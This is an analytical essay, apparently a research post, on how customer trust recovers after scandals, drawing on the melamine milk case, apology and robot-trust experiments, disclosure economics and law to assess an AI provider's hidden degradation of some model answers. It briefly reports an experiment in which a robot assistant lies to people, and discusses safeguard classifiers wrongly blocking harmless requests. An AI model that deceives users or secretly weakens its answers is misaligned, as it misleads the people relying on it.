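The Chinese milk scandal of 2008 did the longest-lasting damage of these cases. Suppliers had been adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to diluted milk so it would pass protein tests. About 300,000 children developed kidney problems, 54,000 went to hospital, and six babies died. The dairy company Sanlu was the main culprit, but the South China Morning Post's *China’s parents haunted by melamine baby milk scandal still favour foreign brands* counts 22 companies that used the chemical.

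Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined Chinese export records with official inspection reports. Export revenue at dairy firms with contaminated products fell by 84% relative to the trend in Chinese industry. Other dairy exporters lost about 54%, or 64% as much, although inspectors had found nothing wrong with their products. Excluding countries that had banned Chinese dairy products did not make the other exporters' losses any smaller.

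Firms that passed government inspections did no better than uninspected firms. In the earlier market example, proof of full quality was worth up to $18 a month per customer after a scandal, but only if customers believed it. Foreign buyers had little reason to believe inspectors from the government that had failed to prevent the contamination, and some may never have heard the results. An auditor of AI services would need to be more independent and better known.

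Uninvolved firms suffered less damage in countries where people knew more about which companies had taken part. Established exporters also suffered less than new ones, presumably because customers already had experience with them. This is a reason to expect the leading AI companies to suffer less from one another's scandals than unofficial resellers do.

Chinese families turned to foreign milk after the melamine scandal and kept buying it, even though the authorities had not found melamine in dairy products again. Sun and colleagues estimate that dairy imports rose by 91% after the scandal and that by 2020 they had grown by 156% relative to other imports. Imported products cost at least 40% more than domestic ones, and the researchers estimate that consumers lost the equivalent of 20% to 30% of their previous spending on dairy.

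Distrust was probably not the only cause of this growth. The researchers allowed for changes in tariffs and family policy, but Chinese consumers were also getting richer. Taipei Times (2019) reports that they saw foreign formula as both safer and a sign of wealth. Surveys still support a role for distrust, because people who lived nearer to the contaminated firms lost more confidence in food safety but not in other kinds of safety, such as medical or traffic safety.

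In 2019, Nestlé's share of the Chinese formula market was four times what it had been before the scandal. A mother of two told the Taipei Times she would not "even consider giving domestic brands a chance, even 10 years later". A year later, eDairyNews reported that domestic companies had rebuilt their share to 44%, and credited the recovery to Feihe, a producer that had not been involved in the scandal.

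A new generation of Chinese companies eventually came to dominate the formula market, according to The China Project's *Chinese parents increasingly trust and buy local infant formula brands*. NutraIngredients' *China formula for success* (2024) ranks Feihe first in December 2023, with a 21.4% share of formula with Chinese labels, followed by Yili with 9.8%. These figures exclude products sold under English labels. Inspectors had found melamine in Yili's products in 2008, so even a company at fault could regain a leading position.

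But the recovery took 15 years, and few parents who bought formula in 2023 had been buying it in 2008. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from new parents who had never stopped trusting domestic brands, while those who were parents during the scandal stayed suspicious. Anthropic's growth in 2026 also came from new customers, so its earlier customers could still distrust it.

### Why did some scandals last longer?

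| Case | Deliberate? | Could customers check the repair? | Substitutes | Effect on innocent sellers | How long sales or use suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Yes, with a speed test | Good, but costly to switch | None known | No clear loss |
| Facebook | It allowed access that another company misused | No | Poor, because friends stayed | None known | No clear loss |
| Volkswagen | Yes | Only with special equipment | Many | Large for other German carmakers | About four years in the US |
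| Madoff | Yes | There was no repair | Banks | About 5% of assets withdrawn | At least four years |
| Chinese milk | Yes, by suppliers | No | Imports, at a higher price | About 54% of exports lost | More than ten years |

The severity of the harm fits the differences in recovery better than deliberate concealment does, because Apple concealed its slowing of phones and kept its customers. A slow phone is annoying, but people will not risk losing their savings or poisoning their children again for a slightly better product. In the two longest-lasting cases, customers also could not judge the product's safety for themselves, and they had alternatives.

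Five cases are too few to separate these causes. In the milk scandal, the harm was severe, buyers could not verify quality, and a substitute was available, so we cannot tell from that case which factor mattered most. The cases also use different measures (withdrawn savings, exports, car sales and daily logins), which respond at different speeds.

### Only famous scandals get studied

Most of these scandals became famous because they were serious or involved well-known companies, and economists need effects large enough to measure. Less dramatic news often has little effect. In 1981, Crafton and colleagues found that announcements of American car recalls did not significantly affect sales of the same brand's other models.

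The resulting bias could be large. In an invented example, 100 companies are caught misleading their customers. Ten of the scandals become famous and reduce each company's sales by 30%, while the other 90 reduce sales by 1%. Someone who studied only the famous scandals would expect a 30% loss, but the average across all 100 companies is 3.9%.

Cheating that nobody discovers doesn't bias estimates of how customers react to a discovery, because the affected customers have nothing to react to. It does matter for deterrence, since a company deciding whether to cheat will also consider the chance that it never gets caught.

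Counting only the companies that still exist also makes recovery look easier than it is, because it leaves out the ones that never recovered. Sanlu went bankrupt within months of the milk scandal, so the 2023 market shares include Yili but not Sanlu.

### What losses should an AI company expect?

Fable 5's hidden limit resembles the iPhone case most closely. Both companies restricted a product on purpose, gave a reason other than saving money and apologised within days of the discovery. Nobody is known to have suffered serious harm in either case, and many customers still thought the product was the best available. AI customers can switch more easily than iPhone owners, but they are less likely to notice that anything is wrong.

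For a leading provider in that position, a reasonable estimate is a loss of 0% to 5% of customers, with recovery within a year. The top of that range is close to the largest loss that battery replacements could have caused Apple, and above the 2.7% of customers that Anthropic's slower growth in June could represent. A 5% loss would be slightly more than the 4% of business customers who cancel in an ordinary month. Losses would be much larger than average among the people whose work the limit targeted.

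The loss would probably be larger if hidden degradation had caused serious harm, such as a weakened medical answer that injured a patient. Volkswagen's 12% fall in American sales and the 5% withdrawn from advisers who had no connection to Madoff suggest a loss of perhaps 5% to 15%, lasting one to four years. This range is more speculative because none of those customers were buying anything like an AI service. Rapid improvement could shorten the recovery by giving former customers a reason to try the company again with each new model, but it could equally help a rival keep them.

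Unofficial resellers are more like Chinese dairy exporters, because customers have little to judge them by and can go back to the official provider if they pay more. A reseller caught substituting models could permanently lose most of its customers, and honest resellers might lose up to half of theirs.

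## Do apologies, explanations and compensation restore trust?

Apple responded to the anger over its slowed iPhones with several remedies, including an apology and discounted batteries, so its sales figures cannot show which of them helped. Researchers can isolate the effect of a remedy in an experiment by offering it to some participants and withholding it from others. The best of these experiments involve job candidates, robots, and strangers playing games for money, so they can only suggest how an AI company's customers would react.

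### Apology or denial?

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues asked 200 students to imagine hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter accused the candidate of understating a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she had not known the rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

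In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether she was guilty. The table shows how willing students were to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | Ruling | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | None | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Incompetence | Guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Incompetence | Innocent | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty | None | 3.57 | 4.45 |
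| Dishonesty | Guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Dishonesty | Innocent | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Without a ruling, it was better to apologise for incompetence and to deny dishonesty. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that people expect even able people to fail sometimes, so admitting one failure does little harm. But people assume that an honest person would never cheat, so they judge someone who admits to cheating once to be dishonest, and later good behaviour hardly changes that judgement.

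Once the ruling went against her, denial no longer helped. Students were much less willing to hire her if she had denied acting dishonestly than if she had apologised. But they did not think her any less honest for the false denial, rating her integrity at 2.72 after the denial and 2.63 after the apology, both very low.

Anthropic could not have denied Fable 5's hidden limit, because its own system card described it. An apology was therefore the better choice, though the integrity ratings suggest it would do little to make the company seem honest. When users complained about Claude Code in April, Anthropic denied secretly weakening it and later admitted to mistakes. These experiments support that response, but a dishonest company would have the same reason to choose it. Kim and colleagues also worry about this incentive, because the students punished false denials so lightly.

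Research on organisations is less clear. Fuoli et al. note that crisis communication specialists have generally recommended that companies apologise, whereas in experiments on individuals, denial worked better after an accusation of deliberate abuse. *An Empirical Examination Of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six organisational responses and found apology and denial the most effective, which gives a company little basis for choosing between them. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite studies in which apologies worked less well after failures of integrity than after failures of competence, and others in which people found an apology more sincere if it mentioned a change in procedure.

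### Does trust recover after a lie?

The candidate's apology included a promise, so Kim and colleagues could not tell which of the two helped. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated them in a game with real money. Each of 262 participants received $6 per round for seven rounds and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If they passed it, it tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the last five.

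Half of the participants first received notes in which the partner falsely promised to return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent some participants an apology, some a promise to return $9 every time, some both and some neither.

When the partner had been selfish but had not lied, good behaviour was enough to restore trust. The researchers' statistical model implies that about 89% of these participants would eventually have passed him their money, even without an apology or a promise. If he had also lied, only about 52% would have. These long-run figures are extrapolated from a short game, but the gap between the two groups was already 36 percentage points by the sixth round.

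The lie may not explain the whole gap, because it also led more people to pass their money in the first two rounds, so the deceived group lost more. The game also made trust easier to recover than it would be in a market. Participants saw what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money, whereas a customer who has cancelled a subscription does not see whether the provider has improved.

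A promise sped up the recovery of trust but did not change its final level. Among people who had not been lied to, it raised the share who passed their money in the third round by 58 percentage points, but by the sixth round the advantage was only about 7 points. Among people who had been lied to, it raised the third-round share by only about 7 points.

The apology had no significant effect in either group. The partner said he had "really screwed up" and was sorry, but he did not mention the lie, give a reason or offer to repay anything. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a fuller apology might have worked.

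Lying was also unprofitable. Averaged over all the messages, a partner who lied would have earned $3.57 more per round than an honest one in the first two rounds, but $2.53 less per round in the next four. By the fifth round, his losses would have exceeded his early gain. But after every round, his victims learned what he had done. A provider whose customers never noticed that it had weakened their answers would keep the early gain and avoid the later loss.

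Anthropic's conduct falls between the two versions of the game. It had disclosed the limit in the system card, but people who had read only the launch post had more reason to feel deceived than those who had read the card.

### Apologies from machines

People also regain some trust in a robot after it apologises. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 students work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted stock. Average trust, on a 0 to 100 scale, was 76.5 after the robot delivered bricks successfully and 57.0 after it failed. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust recovered 38% of the loss.

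After the robot apologized for the delivery failure, ratings of its warmth recovered well, but ratings of its competence recovered only partly. The partial recovery in competence ratings is sensible, since an apology is no evidence that a robot will manage the task next time. Every participant received the apology, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have returned without it.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had a comparison group. In a firefighting video game, a robot teammate refused to come when the player called it. It told 19 players only that it was busy, and another 19 that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both groups, it returned after 30 seconds and cooperated for the rest of the game.

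| Average trust (1 to 10) | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial fall in trust, but players who had heard it regained almost all of their trust by the end. Players who had not heard it regained about half, apparently because the robot went back to being helpful. However, scores on a longer questionnaire fell by about six points out of 100 in both groups between the start and the end of the experiment, so the explanation may have helped less than the single question suggests.

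The robot also had an excellent reason, since it was rescuing someone. Reasons vary in how well they work. *To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, found that excuses, which play down responsibility, helped more than justifications, which accept responsibility but defend the decision. Webb and colleagues describe a similar result from a navigation experiment, in which blaming outside factors repaired trust the most and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it the least. A company that chose to hide a limit cannot honestly play down its responsibility in this way.

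The closest experiment to deliberate concealment by a machine is *Lying About Lying*, by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard (2023). In a simulated emergency drive to a hospital, a robot assistant told people that it had detected police ahead, and they later learned that this was false. None of the apologies fully restored trust. A plain "I'm sorry" worked best, probably because it did not reveal that the robot had lied on purpose. That makes it a poor model for a company whose customers already know what it did. When the robot admitted to lying, explaining why helped.

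### Repeated failures

The evidence is mixed on whether apologies become less convincing each time a problem returns. Webb and colleagues summarise work by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which a robot kept making mistakes, and no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust. But Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, found that acknowledging errors still helped over three failures. Their robot solved puzzles with 54 people and sometimes froze, misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up.

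For the last two kinds of failure, people trusted the robot more if it apologised and said that something might have gone wrong than if it carried on without acknowledging the failure. Naming the exact fault and correcting it did not improve trust further by a statistically significant amount. When the robot froze for 15 seconds and then resumed, acknowledging the pause made no clear difference to trust.

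Promises carry more risk. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Birthe Nesset and co-authors in which a robot promised to do better and then failed again. Trust fell further than when the robot had said nothing.

Anthropic has admitted fault more than once, and its apology for Fable 5 used nearly the same words as its Claude Code postmortem seven weeks earlier. Fortune reminded readers of the Claude Code complaints when it reported the Fable 5 apology. The robot experiments suggest that if Anthropic hid another limit, its promise to make limits visible would make the reaction worse.

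The robot studies are small, with 30 to 54 people in each of the three from 2025 and 2026, and their sessions lasted from about 20 minutes to two hours. They rely mainly on ratings, which can change more easily than how much people use a system. They provide some evidence that a remedy can have an effect, but weaker evidence that the effect would last until a customer's next renewal.

### Which remedy suits a hidden limit?

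A company that apologises for the choice accepts blame, but one that planned to do the same again could apologise just as easily as an honest one. In Schweitzer and colleagues' game, an apology alone did almost nothing to restore trust. Anthropic was right to apologise, since silence or a denial would probably have been worse, but the apology alone gave customers little reason to change their expectations of how the company would behave.

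AI companies have been better at explaining how the degradation happened. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of bugs, which can help customers even if they don't restore trust. For example, a programmer who never left a Claude Code session idle for an hour could rule out the reasoning bug as the cause of her bad results. The explanation of Fable 5's limit was less useful because it described the kind of work affected but didn't identify which answers were weakened.

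Anthropic's developer account also promised users that when a request fell back to a weaker model, "You will see this every time it happens" (WinBuzzer, 2026). Users can see the notices that appear, but they cannot check that every restricted answer has one. In the money game, trust returned because people saw their partner hand back $9 round after round. Fable 5's users cannot see whether Anthropic is hiding limits, so its good behaviour will restore trust more slowly.

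Compensation has some experimental support. Schweitzer and colleagues describe earlier work by Kevin Gibson, William Bottom and Keith Murnighan, who found that apologies and offers of penance helped people cooperate again after one had let the other down. But the apology that Anthropic gave to Fortune did not mention compensation, and it is hard to know how much would be enough. If the 0.03% of requests that Anthropic expected to weaken cost the same as other requests, refunding them would cost it $3 in every $10,000 of revenue. That is too little to show that the company is sincere, and far less than a customer could lose on one failed training run. An itemised refund would still be valuable, because customers could see from it which answers to redo. Resetting everyone's usage limits would give customers more usage but would not identify those answers.

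A guarantee against future degradation would be more convincing than a refund for past degradation, because it costs an honest company much less than a dishonest one. In the earlier market example, a provider saved $40 by degrading a customer's model for a month. If the customer had a 10% chance of proving this, a guaranteed payment of more than $400 would make the degradation unprofitable. If the provider degraded the model for 1,000 customers and had to pay all of them when any one proved it, just over $40 each would be enough, even if each customer had only a 1% chance of proving it.

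Covert degradation is hard to prove because one user's evidence is usually weak. A compensation guarantee that covered accidental bugs would also penalise honest companies, but excluding them would tempt dishonest companies to call every deliberate limit a bug. An outside auditor would need access to the provider's records to settle such disputes.

The evidence therefore favours a change that outsiders can verify, although none of these experiments tested one directly. Such a change would give customers repeated evidence of good behaviour, as the money game did for its players. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 30% chance that a provider still hides a limit, and a monthly audit would find such a limit half the time. After three clean audits, her estimate should fall to about 5%. If she instead relied on her own experience and had a 1% chance of noticing the limit each month, three months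 without a problem would lower her estimate only to about 29%.

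## How well does disclosure work?

A provider can disclose that a model gives some weakened answers in any of four ways: publish a monthly audit, state its policy in a document, keep a public log of changes, or put a notice on each affected answer. These methods differ mainly in how many answers they leave users suspicious of.

At Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%, notices would reduce the suspect answers from 10,000 to three. A change log narrows the search less, to a range of dates. Anthropic dated the Claude Code reasoning bug from 26 March to 10 April, so a programmer who spread 10,000 requests evenly over the year would have about 440 to review, or fewer if she rarely left a session idle. An audit can establish whether the policy, the log and the notices are accurate, but it doesn't identify particular suspect answers.

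All four forms of disclosure have gaps. Few customers will read page 13 of a 319-page system card. A company can't put notices on answers affected by a bug it hasn't found, and it can log the bug only after customers have suffered from it. An auditor's findings may be out of date as soon as the provider changes the model.

### Why would a provider disclose its own faults?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers might reveal their quality even if no law required it, through a process economists call unravelling. Imagine five providers that weaken 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their answers. If none publishes its figure, customers assume the average of 20% for all five, so the two best providers gain by publishing theirs. Customers then assume that the three silent providers weaken 30% on average, so the provider at 20% publishes too. The average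 for the last two is 35%, so the provider at 30% also publishes. Customers can now work out that the only silent provider weakens 40%.

The argument depends on customers being able to check what sellers claim. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, note that voluntary disclosure should reveal as much as compulsory disclosure only if buyers can verify the information at no cost. Otherwise, the provider that weakens 40% of its answers can claim to weaken none. Customers then have no reason to believe that claim from anyone, or to think worse of a provider that stays silent.

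If verification is possible but expensive, the process stops partway. Suppose proving its figure is worth the cost to a provider only if the proof lowers customers' estimate of its share of weakened answers by more than eight percentage points. The three best providers would still pay, because each would lower the estimate by at least ten points compared with staying silent. The provider at 30% would lower it by only five points, so it and the worst provider would stay silent.

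A company may also say nothing because it hasn't discovered a bug, so customers can't safely assume the worst of every company that stays silent. Disclosure can be selective too. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, point out that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks.

People believe a company's admissions more readily than its favorable claims, because a company rarely gains by inventing a fault. Users accepted Anthropic's statement that it was weakening some answers, but many doubted the 0.03% figure that made the practice look small. However, companies also have an incentive not to disclose. Anthropic faced a backlash because it had described its limit, and a rival that never mentioned an identical limit would probably have faced none.

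### What restaurant grades changed

Restaurant hygiene grades avoid the verification problem because a public inspector checks the restaurant. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a letter grade after each inspection. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others let restaurants choose for months.

Jin and Leslie studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and found that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue did not respond to hygiene scores before the cards were introduced, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Scores rose almost as much where display was voluntary, as the unravelling argument predicts, although restaurants may have expected the cards to become compulsory soon.

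The study's best-known estimate, that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, is now disputed. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data back to 1983 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began, so admissions there were already falling. It also applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not introduced grades and found the same apparent benefit.

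Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen compared with central and northern California, but they found no significant difference from the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. The outbreak is a simpler explanation for the pattern, though theirs is possible.

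The dispute also matters for the other results, although Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to show that restaurants were cleaner and inspectors had not just become more generous. Without that fall, the higher scores are weaker evidence of better hygiene. The revenue figures still suggest that customers respond to a simple grade in the window.

Inspectors also have to grade consistently. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that inspectors differed enough to make New York's grades unreliable. Sellers can also change their behavior to get better grades. Ho and colleagues cite research in which report cards for heart surgery left patients worse off overall, because hospitals became choosier about whom they treated. If customers judged AI providers by how many fallback notices they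 showed, a provider could improve its record by weakening answers without showing a notice.

Voluntary grades leave a lot undisclosed, even when they are official. Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced them for restaurants in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. If disclosure had unravelled completely, nearly every restaurant except the worst would have posted its grade.

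### An experiment with AI lemons

Erlei and colleagues tested disclosure directly in a version of Akerlof's market made of simulated AI systems. Each of their 330 participants made ten decisions on each of three tasks: whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems.

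A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, and participants learned the result after every decision. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The ten systems changed after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others had partial disclosure, which meant they also saw an accuracy score for each system. Two thirds of the lemons had low scores, but the rest scored as well as the good systems. The three lemon counts and two levels of disclosure made six groups of 50 people each. Another 30 people, who all faced nine lemons, had full disclosure. They also saw a rating of each system's training data, which identified every lemon.

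The first three columns of this table follow from the design, and the last gives the measured benefit of the accuracy scores.

| Lemons among ten systems | Accuracy of a system chosen at random | Accuracy of a system chosen from those with high scores | Extra coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

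Partial disclosure had no significant effect on how often people delegated at any number of lemons. With six lemons, the scores should have persuaded people to delegate more, because earlier studies suggest that people working alone get about 55% of these decisions right.

When people did delegate, the scores cut their odds of choosing a lemon by about 91% when there were three lemons, 60% when there were six and 55% when there were nine. The 36.4 extra coins amount to about 1.2 more correct answers in every ten, and the 23.8 extra coins to about 0.8 more. People who faced six lemons with scores earned almost as much as people who faced three without scores.

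With nine lemons in the market, participants with no disclosure or partial disclosure still delegated about a third of their decisions, though even a high-scoring system was right only a third of the time. They had also underestimated the number of lemons, and 30 rounds of feedback did little to correct their estimates.

Full disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. People still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Over the session, they earned an average of 147 coins less than they could have expected from delegating everything, a shortfall of about 18%. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems. Some customers may therefore underuse a provider's answers even when the provider labels them honestly.

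The experiment can't show how people react to dishonesty, because no seller in it was caught deceiving anyone. Participants had no history with a company, the labels were always true, and sellers could not change their prices or quality in response. A lemon was also bad for everyone, whereas Fable 5 gave normal answers to almost all its users. The experiment is more like choosing among unknown resellers, and it suggests that a simple, reliable label would help those customers unless most resellers were cheating.

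### Can honesty cost a provider trust?

Disclosure can make people trust the discloser less. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments about trust in people and organisations that had used AI in their work, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed their AI use than in those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the users disclosed it themselves.

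These results give a company a reason to disclose only if it expects to be found out. If admitting a fault costs the company a hypothetical $5 in lost business per customer and being exposed costs it $10, admitting the fault is cheaper only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. The chance may be far lower for a limit that affects only a few requests in 10,000.

The experiments tested disclosure that AI was used, not that answers had been weakened, and compared it with silence when people had no reason to be suspicious. After a scandal, customers are already suspicious, and a notice may reassure them. Nobody seems to have tested this, so it is unknown whether a fallback notice reduces trust, or by how much.

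### What Fable 5's users see now

When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers it. Users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. They can also turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or choose a weaker model.

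This is much better than an unmarked answer, but it has drawbacks. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, so someone who overlooks the notice may ask the weaker model several unrelated questions. The classifiers also read files, search results and the model's memory, so text that the user didn't write can trigger them. Anthropic also charges for requests flagged as frontier development, even when it blocks them before the model writes anything. It says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but users whose harmless requests are flagged by mistake are charged too.

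Making the limit visible was expected to increase false positives. It is hard to tell how much it did, because Anthropic changed other safeguards that summer and has published no separate figure for frontier development. Fallbacks were already common in demanding work before the change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index when tested before launch.

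The clearest increase came on 1 July, when Fable 5 returned with its new cybersecurity classifier. BridgeMind reran its tests the next day, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. According to the blog rentierdigital, nine of the 12 debugging tasks had fallen back to Opus 4.8 and were scored as zero. The fall was therefore weak evidence about Fable 5's ability, though it mattered to people who wanted Fable 5 to debug their code. This time, outsiders could identify the cause quickly because the fallbacks were visible.

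Anthropic had accepted many of these mistakes in advance. In its redeployment announcement, it explained that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It said it had made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

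Later updates removed many of the false positives. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results, but it still passed questions about virology, toxicology and drug design to Opus 5. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 followed in September with 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic also published scores for Fable 5.1 and for Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. On one test of difficult technical tasks, safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points, a kind of figure that customers did not have for the hidden limit.

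By September, Anthropic listed frontier development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It gave no numbers, so the rate could still be high. But if the statement is right, the company built a visible safeguard within three months that was fairly precise by its own standards. That would weaken its original case for secrecy, which was that such a safeguard would be hard to build quickly.

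Telling users when a safeguard affects their request probably also helps make the safeguard more precise. Users can report requests that were wrongly flagged, and Anthropic says it uses such reports to narrow its classifiers. If a hidden safeguard just makes an answer slightly worse, the user has nothing to report, so the company may see few complaints even if the safeguard makes many mistakes. Notices also give faster feedback to people who probe safeguards, but Anthropic already accepts that drawback for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be more dangerous.

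Anthropic's 9 November launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes Fable as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Its comparison of Fable with Mythos does not mention frontier development, so a reader of that passage couldn't tell whether the limit still applied. The June launch post had the same omission. Notices make such an omission less harmful, because users would still learn of the limit when it affected them.

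### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act has no rule specifically about covert degradation. As Erlei and colleagues explain, Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label AI-generated content. A provider could do both and still secretly weaken its answers. Article 53 comes closer, since it requires makers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. That information should arguably include any hidden limit, but a general description might be enough, rather than a notice on each answer.

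California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, similarly requires developers to publish any generally applicable restrictions on a new model's use. A paragraph in a system card could satisfy a requirement like this, and such a paragraph was the only disclosure Fable 5's users had in June.

Ordinary consumer law may require more. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to leave out information that an average consumer needs, if the omission is likely to change what the consumer buys. France's €25 million fine against Apple is the closest precedent because it was for this kind of misleading omission. Apple had not told iPhone owners about the slowdown.

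If a digital service lacks something consumers can reasonably expect, the EU's Digital Content Directive protects the provider only if the buyer knew of that specific shortfall and accepted it expressly and separately. Disclosing the shortfall on page 13 of a system card would probably not be enough. If the provider later makes the service noticeably worse, it must usually tell consumers in advance and let them cancel without charge.

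In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading statements and omissions that matter to a reasonable customer's choice. Anthropic's launch post promised to discuss each new safeguard but left one out, which would help such a case. But the company disclosed that safeguard elsewhere the same day, which would weaken the case.

The small number of weakened answers would be a problem for any of these claims. If a limit affects three requests in 10,000, it is hard to argue that an average consumer would have bought something else. The organisations Anthropic expected the limit to affect had more to lose, but the two EU directives protect individuals buying for private purposes, so a company that trains models would have to rely mostly on its contract. No court appears to have decided how these rules apply to a hidden limit on an AI model.

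Proposals from 2026 address only parts of the problem. The framework that Anthropic began drafting in June with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would rate the severity of ways around a model's safeguards, but it would not set out what customers should be told. Erlei and colleagues recommend requiring minimum disclosures in a standard format. These would appear where people decide whether to use an AI system, not in separate documents. For covert degradation, this could mean a notice on every restricted answer and a published count of restrictions in each category. An auditor would still have to check that count against the provider's records, because a provider that hides a limit can also leave it out of the count.

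## What does covert degradation cost?

Notices on weakened answers can bring more false positives, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much covert degradation costs. For a firm that uses an AI model, the cost has three parts. Some answers are worse. Once the firm finds out, it also spends more on checking, and it stops giving the model some tasks that the model would have done well. The monthly cost is

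N × d × f × L + extra checks × cost of a check + withdrawn tasks × value of a task

where N is the number of tasks, d is the share degraded, f is the rise in the chance of failure, and L is the loss from a failure.

### An ordinary firm

Suppose a firm gives the model 10,000 tasks a month and the provider degrades 0.03% of them, the share Anthropic estimated for Fable 5. As in the earlier examples, degradation raises the chance of failure by 40 percentage points and each failure costs $500. After learning of the limit, the firm checks a further 10% of its tasks at $2 each and stops using the model for 5%. Each task it withdraws costs it $20, the amount it gained by using the model instead of another method, after allowing for ordinary failures.

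| | Calculation | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answers | 3 × 0.4 × $500 | $600 |
| Extra checking | 1,000 × $2 | $2,000 |
| Withdrawn work | 500 × $20 | $10,000 |
| Total | | $12,600 |

The firm's reaction makes up 95% of the total cost. For many firms, it would be the only cost, because Anthropic expected the weakened requests to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Apart from the 0.03%, these numbers are all assumptions, but published figures can replace some of them. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to assess 100,000 real conversations. It estimated that the average task would have cost $55 in labour and that Claude cut the time needed by about 80%, a saving of about $44 per task. This is probably too high, because it leaves out the time people spent checking or improving the answer afterwards. Randomised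 trials that Anthropic lists found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some found that AI slowed people down. On a $55 task, those savings would be worth between $8 and $31.

*GDPval* (2025), which describes OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, gives a way to estimate the cost of checking. It adds the time the model takes, the time an expert needs to review the result, and the time a person needs to fix the work multiplied by the chance that it isn't good enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review alone would limit GPT-5's speedup on these tasks to 3.6 times. A review therefore takes about 28% as long as doing the task by hand, and would cost about $15 for a $55 task if the same proportion holds for shorter work.

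The same method gives a low figure for the loss from a failure. If a reviewer catches the failure and someone redoes the whole task, the firm loses $55 instead of $500. The consequences of failures that nobody catches vary too much for a general figure.

| Assumption | Example | Range | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
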